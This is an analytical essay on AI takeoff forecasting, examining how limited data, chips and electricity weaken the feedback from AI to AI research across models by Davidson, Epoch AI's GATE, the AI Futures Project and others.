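At the historical pace of 1.28-fold a year, chips would achieve the full 200-fold improvement in about 21 years. At 88% a year, the rate at which FLOP per dollar eventually grows in Davidson's model after wake-up, they would achieve it in six years. His simple takeoff needs only a little over one order of magnitude of improvement in FLOP per dollar, so the current kind of chip could supply it unless most of the 200-fold improvement has already happened before takeoff.

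These limits concern energy, but manufacturing cost could stop falling much sooner. A chip that does 200 times as many operations per joule but costs 200 times as much to make would save electricity without giving developers many more operations per dollar.

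## How missing inputs weaken the feedback from AI to AI research

In Davidson's full model, automation cuts takeoff from 12 years to 5, because AI speeds up the research that improves it. Much of this feedback happens in software, without new factories, as better algorithms make AI more capable and so quicker to find the next improvement. A shortage of data, or of chips for experiments, can weaken this feedback even while algorithms keep improving.

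### When progress speeds up by itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop has to be for progress to accelerate while everything outside it stays constant, including the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on three elasticities:

- φ, the self-feedback, is the percentage change in the pace of discovery when algorithmic quality rises by one percent and capability stays the same.
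- a is the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic quality rises by one percent.
- b is the percentage rise in the pace of discovery when capability rises by one percent.

Algorithmic progress accelerates when

φ + a·b > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the pace of discovery divided by the current level of quality. When quality doubles, the pace has to more than double for the growth rate to rise. If φ is 0.4 and a·b is 0.5, their sum is 0.9, and a doubling of quality makes the pace 1.87 times as fast, so the growth rate falls by about 7%. If a·b is 0.8 instead, the sum is 1.2, the pace becomes 2.3 times as fast, and the growth rate rises by 15%.

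In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, φ is well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1. Acceleration therefore depends on a·b. If either a or b is close to zero, the loop adds little, even if the other is large.

Full automation of research does not guarantee acceleration, because each improvement could be so much harder to find than the last that progress slows. This possibility counts against the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. The elasticities can also change, so an acceleration that starts may not last.

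### What a shortage of data does to the loop

If capability depends only on training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, doubling either has the same effect, no matter how much text the developer has. Cunningham and colleagues use this symmetry to estimate a, because the effect of compute is much easier to measure than that of algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Across existing models, each doubling of compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points. Under the product rule, doubling algorithmic quality must also add about 4.5 points.

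But developers also used increasing amounts of text over those years, so the 4.5 points reflect growth in both text and compute. One version of the paper's model includes data as an input to capability, but the calibration has no value for it.

The scaling law, with the corrected constants, can give a rough estimate for Chinchilla. The calculation holds the model's text and training compute fixed while algorithms improve, and assumes that capability depends only on loss. It starts from the example above, with φ at 0.4 and a·b at 0.8. The table compares the case where better algorithms get nothing more out of each token with the case where a quarter of the improvement, measured in OOMs, consists of getting more out of the same text.

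| Improvement in algorithms so far | a, no data savings | φ + a·b | a, a quarter saves data | φ + a·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.20 | 100% | 1.20 |
| 10-fold | 64% | 0.91 | 92% | 1.13 |
| 100-fold | 35% | 0.68 | 83% | 1.06 |
| 1,000-fold | 17% | 0.54 | 75% | 1.00 |

The percentages give *a* relative to its starting value. Fixed text lowers *a* almost not at all at first, because a developer with a well-balanced model gains as much from a slightly larger effective model as from slightly more text. The reduction grows as the model and the text become more unbalanced. Without data savings, a tenfold improvement in algorithms is enough to turn acceleration into slowdown. If a quarter of the improvement saves data, acceleration lasts until algorithms are about a thousand times better. If about half did, *a* would not fall at all.

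A fall in a also means that capability accelerates less than algorithms do. Cunningham and colleagues include a term for this in the condition for capability, but put it close to zero because the index has risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Text was growing throughout, so that straight line is weak evidence of what happens when text is fixed. In the example without data savings, the term would subtract about 0.17 from the sum at the start and 0.23 after a tenfold improvement. The subtraction at the start would already leave capability barely accelerating.

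As algorithms contribute less to capability and new data contributes more, progress depends more on a second loop, in which revenue from capable AI pays for more data. Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to be slower because they depend on sales, investment and data collection.

A data shortage affects some skills much more than others, and the software loop depends only on the skills used in AI research, such as programming. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones used across the economy. Algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI made little progress in most occupations. This would bring the start of takeoff forward much more than its end.

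A lack of training compute could break the same link. To illustrate algorithms that help only at large scale, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme formula, in which T is training compute and Q is algorithmic quality, in suitable units:

capability = min(Q, T) · T

While Q is below T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once Q passes T, they add nothing, so a is zero and the loop stops until the developer has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this is inevitable. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they kept making their runs larger. With compute fixed, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

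### How strong the loop was in 2026

To calibrate the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three numbers:

r · p · 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research, as in Davidson's model, and p is the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point. The 6.5 is their estimate of a, equivalent to the 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that algorithms and research inputs are each growing about threefold a year, so r is 1. The threshold for p is then 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

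They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies at that time found no clear productivity gain for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.6, which is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

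Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. That figure was reported by workers in a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. Faster engineers also speed up only part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research costs and the inputs combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function, making labour four times as productive raises research output by a factor of 1.6, or 3% per point.

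But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was probably rising. If each of the first eight points had added 3%, each of the last eight would have had to add about 15%, which is right at the threshold, to produce a fourfold gain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests its researchers find the models much more useful than before, though it doesn't show how much their research has sped up.

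The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. With research inputs still growing threefold a year, it changes as follows:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research (r) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI, including post-training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold rate, the estimated 9% is above the threshold, which reverses the conclusion. But that rate includes gains from better data, while the measure of research effort includes only staff and compute. If spending on data grew faster than threefold a year, adding it to the measure would give a lower r and a higher threshold. A fixed supply of text would also raise the threshold. In the scaling-law example without data savings, the threshold would be 24% after a tenfold improvement in algorithms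 and 44% after a hundredfold one.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating p from budgets. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference implies that one index point is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of a model. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. At 35%, a developer would need to spend about half its budget this way to reach the 15% threshold. At 16%, even spending the entire budget this way would fall just short.

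No laboratory publishes that share. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the figures that laboratories could release, along with:

- the training compute of models since 2024
- spending on researchers, experiments and data, and how fast each is growing
- algorithmic efficiency at several sizes of training run, to show whether the gain depends on scale
- randomised trials of how much a more capable model raises research productivity

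Figures on what laboratories spend on data would help most with the question of missing inputs, because almost no estimates exist. For experiments, a cheap substitute for a trial would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

More productive researchers help less if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A fixed stock of chips does little to hold back a growing population of AI researchers if good reasoning can replace most experiments, but otherwise experimental compute becomes the bottleneck.

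Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, from how AI companies respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will use much more compute per researcher, so a stronger response means a higher σ. Their data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, though these spans add up to 25. Wages come from financial statements where possible and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites, and compute prices come from the cost of renting chips.

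They estimated σ in two ways, once measuring research compute by the number of operations and once by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest training run. If research compute and the largest run both grow a hundredfold, the first measure rises a hundredfold and the second stays the same.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
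|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction based on local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

When the input is raw compute, the main estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) implies that researchers and compute are strong substitutes, because compute became much cheaper relative to wages and companies' use of it per employee grew even faster. When the input is near-frontier experiments, σ is close to zero, which makes researchers and experiments nearly perfect complements. That main estimate is slightly negative, which the model doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their other checks as qualitatively similar, yet changing how they calculate compute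 prices lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, and a value below 1 makes researchers and compute complements.

To work out what each estimate implies, they imagine an AI that can fully replace human researchers, with the stock of chips held fixed. In their research function, λ allows for duplicated work. If s is the weight of experimental compute, algorithmic progress explodes under these conditions:

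- σ above 1: φ + λ > 1
- σ equal to 1: φ + (1 − s)·λ > 1
- σ below 1: φ > 1

The condition for σ above 1 is plausible, since some estimates for software meet it. The condition for σ below 1 is much harder to meet, because a φ above 1 would mean that a constant number of human researchers could already produce an explosion.

The near-frontier estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments per company constant and puts training compute on both sides of the fitted equation, which is partly why the equation explains 98% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

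*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives some independent support for the idea that experiments need to be large. It reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This makes near-frontier experiments the more realistic input, but it doesn't show that their σ is close to zero.

### The case for acceleration from software alone

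Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the opposing case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Once AI can do all AI research, they argue, software improvements alone might be enough for progress to accelerate. If doubling algorithmic quality doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run, and each doubling of research more than doubles algorithmic quality (r > 1), then each doubling takes less time than the last.

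Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn this argument into a forecast. Their median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after adjustments for compute bottlenecks and for AI becoming smarter. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating, at least for a while, after the initial boost from automation.

The historical evidence on r is weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research. The central estimates are above 1, with wide margins of error on both sides. Counting papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. An alternative estimate, based on growth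 in OpenAI's staff and compute, is about 0.96. It omits research outside OpenAI, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

A fixed supply of chips makes the condition much stricter. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. If research follows a Cobb-Douglas function that gives compute that weight, extra AI researchers contribute only a third as much as they would without the compute bottleneck, so r has to exceed 3. Davidson used an r of 1.25 for software in 2023. At that value, each doubling of algorithmic quality would take 13% less time than the last without the bottleneck, but 38% more time with it.

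If researchers and experiments are complements, research speed also has a ceiling. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates that with ρ at −0.2 (a σ of 0.83), unlimited superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. With his 2023 guess of −0.5 and equal weights, the ceiling would be only fourfold. Such a ceiling rules out endless acceleration but could still allow a very short takeoff, since at 30 times the present pace a year's progress would take 12 days.

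One reader replied that the ceiling must be higher, because experimental compute had grown by about 8 orders of magnitude since 2012 and research labour by only 3 or 4. If the two were strong complements, labour would be a severe bottleneck by now, and extra compute would add almost nothing. Davidson accepted this argument for raw compute and concluded that ρ was probably above −0.2. He thought the argument was weaker if the input was measured in near-frontier experiments, because their number had hardly grown.

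The same reader imagined a company whose researchers think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's median technical employee. It would probably progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, it would be odd for the benefit of faster and better researchers to stop at exactly the present human level. In the discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calls this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. I find it persuasive against a ceiling just above today's pace, but it is little help in estimating whether the ceiling is 10 or 1,000 times today's pace.

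Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. This is one narrow task, and later models may do better. But if agents run out of ideas this quickly, running more of them adds little even when chips are plentiful.

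Fixed data is a different problem, because studies of the software loop often count better data as a software improvement. Forethought estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 OOMs before reaching physical limits. About 5 of these come from learning as efficiently as a person does. The rest come from surpassing human learning, partly by using better and more plentiful training material than people have. Forethought also counts synthetic data as software. A developer who cannot get better data therefore loses part of the 12 OOMs. If the developer's algorithms also don't reduce the amount of text needed for training, only the 1.8 OOMs that were possible for Chinchilla under the scaling law remain.

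Even then, the loop would not stop altogether. A better algorithm could still let a smaller model trained on the same text match the old model's performance, and the same chips could run more copies of it. The number of AI systems doing research would keep rising while their ability levelled off. Ho and Whitfill doubt that more copies alone would achieve much, since unlimited copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. More copies would also compete for the same chips to run their experiments.

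Another reader in the discussion of Davidson's article objected that researchers need experience as well as intelligence. AI can practise writing fast code endlessly, but choosing a good research direction is much harder to practise. Davidson replied that many AI systems working in parallel could gather more experience in a year than a human expert does in a lifetime, so he expects no long delay. The reader answered that the kind of experience matters more than the amount, because good judgement at the frontier comes from contact with frontier experiments. Those experiments need a lot of compute, so a shortage of chips also limits the data available for learning this skill.

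## Takeoff simulations with and without the missing constraints

Simulations can follow the feedback from AI to AI research year by year, but a short sum already shows how much a shortage of chips might matter. In a set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson uses an effective FLOP gap of 3.5 OOMs. He estimates how fast each source of effective compute will grow while AI crosses it, in OOMs a year:

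| Source of growth | Last decade | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

At 1.3 OOMs a year, takeoff lasts 2.7 years. If a shortage of chips or electricity stops physical compute from growing at the start, algorithms have to supply all 3.5 OOMs, which takes 4.4 years. If half of the algorithmic gain also depends on growing compute, because researchers need ever larger experiments to find it, takeoff lasts 8.8 years.

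This is only an illustration, because it holds every rate constant and leaves out the feedback. Davidson's 0.8 for algorithms is twice the rate of the last decade because he expects AI to speed up research. AIs doing research need chips, so a freeze could prevent part of that speed-up. But better algorithms let the same chips run more of these AIs, so algorithmic progress might exceed 0.8 before takeoff ends.

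In Davidson's simulations, most of the acceleration comes late. Software quality doubles every 2.9 years ten years before full automation, every 1.2 years two years before, and about every ten weeks one year before. FLOP per dollar follows a similar pattern, eventually doubling every 0.3 years. At that pace, a dollar buys ten times as many operations within a year, while a new chip factory takes about two years to build.

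### What moves the results of Davidson's model

In Epoch AI's simulations, the training requirement for AGI and the effective FLOP gap affected the length of takeoff most, though Epoch AI describes its test of the parameters as superficial.

Someone updating the model in 2025 came closest to testing chip supply. Raising annual growth in world semiconductor spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% made takeoff about four months faster. Davidson treats this spending as a count of chips, so the result suggests that the pace of factory building matters fairly little in his model. One likely reason is that the largest training run can grow for a while by taking a bigger share of existing chips.

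The 2023 review that warned of polluted training text also included a re-run of the model with one number changed, the exponent that penalizes parallel research. The model raises research output to this power before adding it to the running total. With Davidson's exponent of 0.7, a doubling of research counts as a 1.6-fold increase, and a hundredfold increase counts as 25-fold. The reviewer lowered the exponent to 0.1, so that a hundredfold increase counts as only 1.6-fold, and the model's date for full automation moved from 2040 to 2045.

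A reader repeated the change with other settings and found shorter delays of two years with the model's aggressive settings and three years with the reader's own. The critic replied that five years was right for the best-guess settings. With aggressive settings, the model reaches full automation in 2027, which leaves little time for any change to take effect, and with conservative settings the delay would be longer than five years.

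The reader also argued that the full penalty for parallel projects shouldn't apply if AI takes over the coding and the same researchers work twice as fast, because nobody has added a parallel project. This seems right for AI assistants, but less so for thousands of AI researchers working side by side.

Neither run tested limits on data or energy. The penalty can't represent a shortage of text, because it slows the search for better algorithms, while a shortage of text reduces what a developer gains from algorithms already found.

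### GATE, which chooses its own investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced a successor, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which keeps effective compute as the measure of AI capability. Davidson sets the growth of spending by hand, whereas GATE uses an imaginary planner, a common device in economics, to divide the world's income among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner tries to maximize the value of total consumption over time. Within the effective FLOP gap, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

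The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), represents limits on chip supply as a cost of haste. Write x for the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock. Each unit then costs the normal price multiplied by:

[(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·a·x)

The constant *a* sets how early the extra cost appears, and χ, which Epoch AI puts above 2, sets how steeply it rises. With invented values of 1 for *a* and 3 for χ, compute costs 1.1 times the normal price when the existing stock grows by 10% a year, 2.3 times at 100%, and 7 times at 300%. A rising price is more realistic than a fixed one, but the planner can always get more chips by paying more, so GATE has no equivalent of the memory shortage of 2026.

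GATE also assumes that 30% of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and that progress slows as hardware and software approach their limits. If chips can improve by four orders of magnitude in total, then once they have improved by two, research produces half as much growth as it would without a limit.

GATE has no term for data, and it includes energy only as part of the cost of a data centre and through a heat limit, which caps usable compute at 2 × 10^38 operations a year. Epoch AI gets this figure by multiplying the best efficiency that the current kind of chip could reach, 4 × 10^15 operations per joule, by 1% of the solar energy that the Earth receives in a year. The cap allows about 14 million TWh of electricity a year, some 15,000 times what the IEA projects for all data centres in 2030. A lack of power stations or grid connections would stop developers long before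 heat did.

The planner's spending on compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI released the model. Even under conservative assumptions, the world gathers enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year.

With GATE's default settings, AI investment immediately reaches 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the optimal investment for 2025 even higher, at $25 trillion. For comparison, the high-bandwidth memory made in 2025 was enough for about 11 million B200 chips, which would have cost about $350 billion. Much of the planner's money would go into factories and research rather than chips, but GATE still seems to set the extra cost of investing quickly much too low.

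Epoch AI warns that GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. One assumption is that AI improves only through more physical computation and better algorithms. Epoch AI recommends using the model to study the general pattern of automation and trusting the exact numbers much less.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed GATE and thought its simulated takeoff was far too slow. He credited it with a better account of how automation earns money that pays for chip factories. He mainly objected that it effectively leaves out AI that works faster or better than people, and so misses how such AI could speed up research or factory construction. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely. He added that the paper doesn't discuss how developers split compute between experiments and other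 uses, although he believed research took more of it than training or useful inference.

Greenblatt's objection and the concern about missing inputs can both be right, because leaving out superhuman research makes the simulated takeoff too slow, while leaving out data and grid connections makes it too fast. We can't use GATE to tell which error is larger because it includes none of these factors.

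### Davidson's model with newer numbers

By 2025, compute and algorithms had both grown faster than Davidson expected. That year's update of his model raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year, using newer estimates of four- to fivefold for training compute and threefold for algorithms. It also lowered the training compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations, assuming 2022 algorithms.

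The lower requirement rests on a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research. The author estimated that those systems had used about 10^27 effective operations, then applied Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more. The first change is supported by observed growth rates, which are much stronger evidence than any for the 2.5%.

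| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Neither change adds data or electricity to the model. The author discusses them separately and expects energy to limit training runs first, at about 10^29 physical operations, followed by money, then chip production and data at about 10^30. The author expects most of these limits to matter only after 2030.

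If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2022, they will be well over a thousand times better by late 2028. A run equivalent to 2 × 10^32 operations with 2022 algorithms would then need a little over 10^29 physical operations, about the level at which the author expects energy to become a limit. It could need fewer if AI had already sped up software research by then.

The update also makes a shortage of text more likely to affect the forecast, even though the shortage is smaller, because full automation arrives much sooner and algorithms have less time to make up the difference. At 20 tokens per parameter, the lower requirement calls for about 26,000 trillion tokens, which is nearly 90 times the effective stock of text, compared with about 6,000 times for Davidson's requirement. If all of the threefold yearly progress in algorithms went into getting more out of the same text, the shortage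 would end in 2026. If half did, it would end in 2030, more than a year after the simulated date. In a similar calculation for Davidson's original version, the shortage ended about four years before his median date for AGI.

A separate set of scenarios includes limits on money and energy. In the central scenario, the growth of training compute slows from about fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by 2030, and algorithmic progress slows by about half as much. Full automation still arrives in 2027 or 2028. In the conservative scenario, compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, the gap is wider, and full automation arrives in the mid-2030s.

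However, the author worked out these scenarios in a spreadsheet, outside Davidson's simulation. The spreadsheet includes the new limits, which the simulation lacks, but leaves out most of the simulation's feedback from AI to research and the economy. The only exception is a burst of progress just before full automation, added by hand. Slower compute growth in the spreadsheet therefore has no effect on how much AI helps with research.

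In the updated simulation, hardware efficiency rises about 10,000-fold in the two years around full automation, far more than the 200-fold gain in energy efficiency still possible for the current kind of chip. Unless manufacturing also became far cheaper, developers would need a new kind of chip, and factories to make it, within those two years. Most of the simulated rise comes after full automation, so this problem affects what happens after takeoff more than how long takeoff lasts.

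### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, released *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in December 2025. The model estimates the training requirement from METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model extends the trend in time horizons to an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI developer's entire coding staff. It then simulates how AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste.

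The group compared the new model with the one it had used for AI 2027. The earlier version predicted superhuman coders in January 2027, and the new one predicts them in December 2031. The group divides the five years as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before superhuman coders arrive | 2 years |
| Slower growth of compute and research staff | 1 year |
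| Adding compute for experiments as an input | 1 year |

The last two rows come closer than any other published result to comparing a forecast with and without a constraint on compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027. The new model projects slower growth, and the group mentions limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as possible causes of a slowdown. But all of these limits enter the model through the projected growth of compute and staff, so a user can't test a power shortage separately from a chip shortage. The one-year delay in the third row also combines the effects of compute and staff.

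The model implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, thinks modelling data properly would lengthen the forecast a bit, at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on. He moved his own median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly for this reason and partly to allow for unknown errors in the model.

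Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, considers data efficiency one of the two most plausible limits of current methods. But he thinks AI might automate nearly all AI research without solving that problem, because developers could train on a much wider range of practice tasks and learn from all the AI agents already in use. Both views are judgements, and the model has no setting for either.

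After coding is automated, further gains in coding matter less because compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. In the median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

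The model also leaves out some ways of relieving a chip shortage: AI that automates hardware research or chip production, and researchers who switch to projects that need less compute. Lifland therefore raised his estimate of the chance that superintelligence follows an Automated Coder within three years from 43% to 60%. His adjustments for missing inputs thus make takeoff start later but then proceed faster.

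A correction in January 2026 moved the new model's dates slightly later and made its takeoff slightly slower. Later in 2026, the group used a worked example with an 18-month takeoff, from an Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top human experts.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a small takeoff model around that 18-month figure to study international agreements to pause AI. It treats chips, data centres and electricity as a single stock of compute that doubles every six months, and has no term for data. Capability advances according to this equation:

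pace of progress = research productivity × (compute used for research)^0.5

Research productivity rises tenfold during takeoff, as more capable models help more. If compute grows more slowly, doubling once a year, the equation gives a takeoff of about 22 months instead of 18. If compute stops growing, takeoff lasts about 32 months. Takeoff still finishes because research productivity rises, but Gan assumes that rise and doesn't estimate it from evidence.

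The opposite assumption gives a very different answer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, suppose that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, so that extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. Using Q for algorithmic quality and E for experimental compute, their research function is:

rate of change of Q = constant × Q^(1−β) × E^λ

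When E grows steadily, Q eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, so Whitfill and colleagues conclude that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute. Halving compute growth would then halve growth in time horizons. With human researchers added to the function, growth in time horizons would fall by about 45% instead.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the argument on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute on logarithmic axes, over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat at the top. One possible explanation is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. When Whitfill and colleagues used the scaling law to correct for the changing ratio of text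 to parameters, the straight line explained 95% of the variation, up from 91%. This is only slight evidence that the ratio affects useful skills as well as loss, because it comes from two families and most of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending plans, which imply slower compute growth after about 2028. AI with a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because AI has further to go after the slowdown begins. If the flattening is real and continues, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

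Slower growth in compute causes these delays, whatever the reason for the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues convert planned spending into operations by assuming that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. A shortage of electricity or memory that kept OpenAI from spending as planned would add to the delay.

The assumption about research matters even more when compute is frozen. Under the research function that Whitfill and colleagues use, algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly. With an initial rate of 0.8 OOMs a year and Whitfill and colleagues' ratio of 0.95 for λ/β, crossing the gap from Davidson's slides would take about 70 years if λ is 0.5 and more than 2,000 years if λ is 1.

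| Calculation | Takeoff with growing compute | Takeoff with frozen compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's equation | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| Davidson's slides | 2.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Davidson's slides, half the algorithmic gain needs growing compute | 2.7 years | 8.8 years |
| Davidson's longer report, without automation | 8 years | about 30 years |
| Davidson's slides with research that depends only on experimental compute | 2.7 years | 70 years or more |

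The rows don't all measure the same takeoff, because Gan's starts with an Automated Coder. But the last column varies mostly because of different assumptions about research. If AI researchers can keep improving algorithms with the chips they have, a chip shortage might add a year or two. If they can't, the shortage could stop takeoff in practice. Evidence on how well researchers can replace experiments would narrow the forecasts more than another estimate of chip production.

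### Whether compute will slow at all

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown because larger data centres take longer to plan and build, and because investors facing uncertain returns will prefer to expand in steps, checking what each one earns before paying for the next. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* (2025) describes a study for Google DeepMind that extended the trends in compute, power and data to 2030 and found that every bottleneck could probably be overcome. Both conclusions can hold, since developers may overcome every obstacle but take longer to do so than before.

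In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expect limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to partly offset this, but they don't simulate either effect. Whitfill and colleagues' main model rules out the offset because it assumes that new algorithms come only from experimental compute.

### Which inputs each model contains

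| Model | Data | Electricity | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's full model, including the 2023 re-run | Absent, with a rough adjustment to Davidson's final forecast | Only through FLOP per dollar | A chip count that grows at a chosen rate |
| *GATE* | Absent | Part of the cost of compute, plus a very distant heat limit | A price that rises with the speed of expansion |
| 2025 update of Davidson's model | Absent, but discussed as a later limit | Slower compute growth, in the spreadsheet only | As in Davidson's model, with slower compute growth in the spreadsheet |
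| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Assumed to keep pace with algorithms, then adjusted by hand | Part of a projection of total compute | Part of a projection of total compute |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Absent from the forecast, but corrected for in the test on model families | Not separate from compute | Not separate from compute |
| Gan | Absent | Part of a single compute stock | Part of a single compute stock |

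Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration isn't in the table because it gives no dates.

Modellers have simulated slower growth in total compute, a rising cost of rapid expansion, and a heavier penalty on parallel research. None of the models in the table simulates a takeoff in which the supply of text stops growing while compute keeps growing, or in which developers own chips that they can't connect to the grid. No simulation supports either those who expect these shortages to cause long delays or those who expect algorithms or synthetic data to prevent them. The first group relies on arguments and on separate calculations like the ones with the scaling law.

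A modeller could add data limits to an existing simulation such as GATE without building a new model. GATE accepts any function that links effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do, so the modeller could replace its straight line with a curve that flattens as text runs short. The curve would have to flatten less for programming, where AI can generate and check its own practice material, than for work that leaves few records. This difference would be hard to estimate because almost no measurements exist for most occupations.
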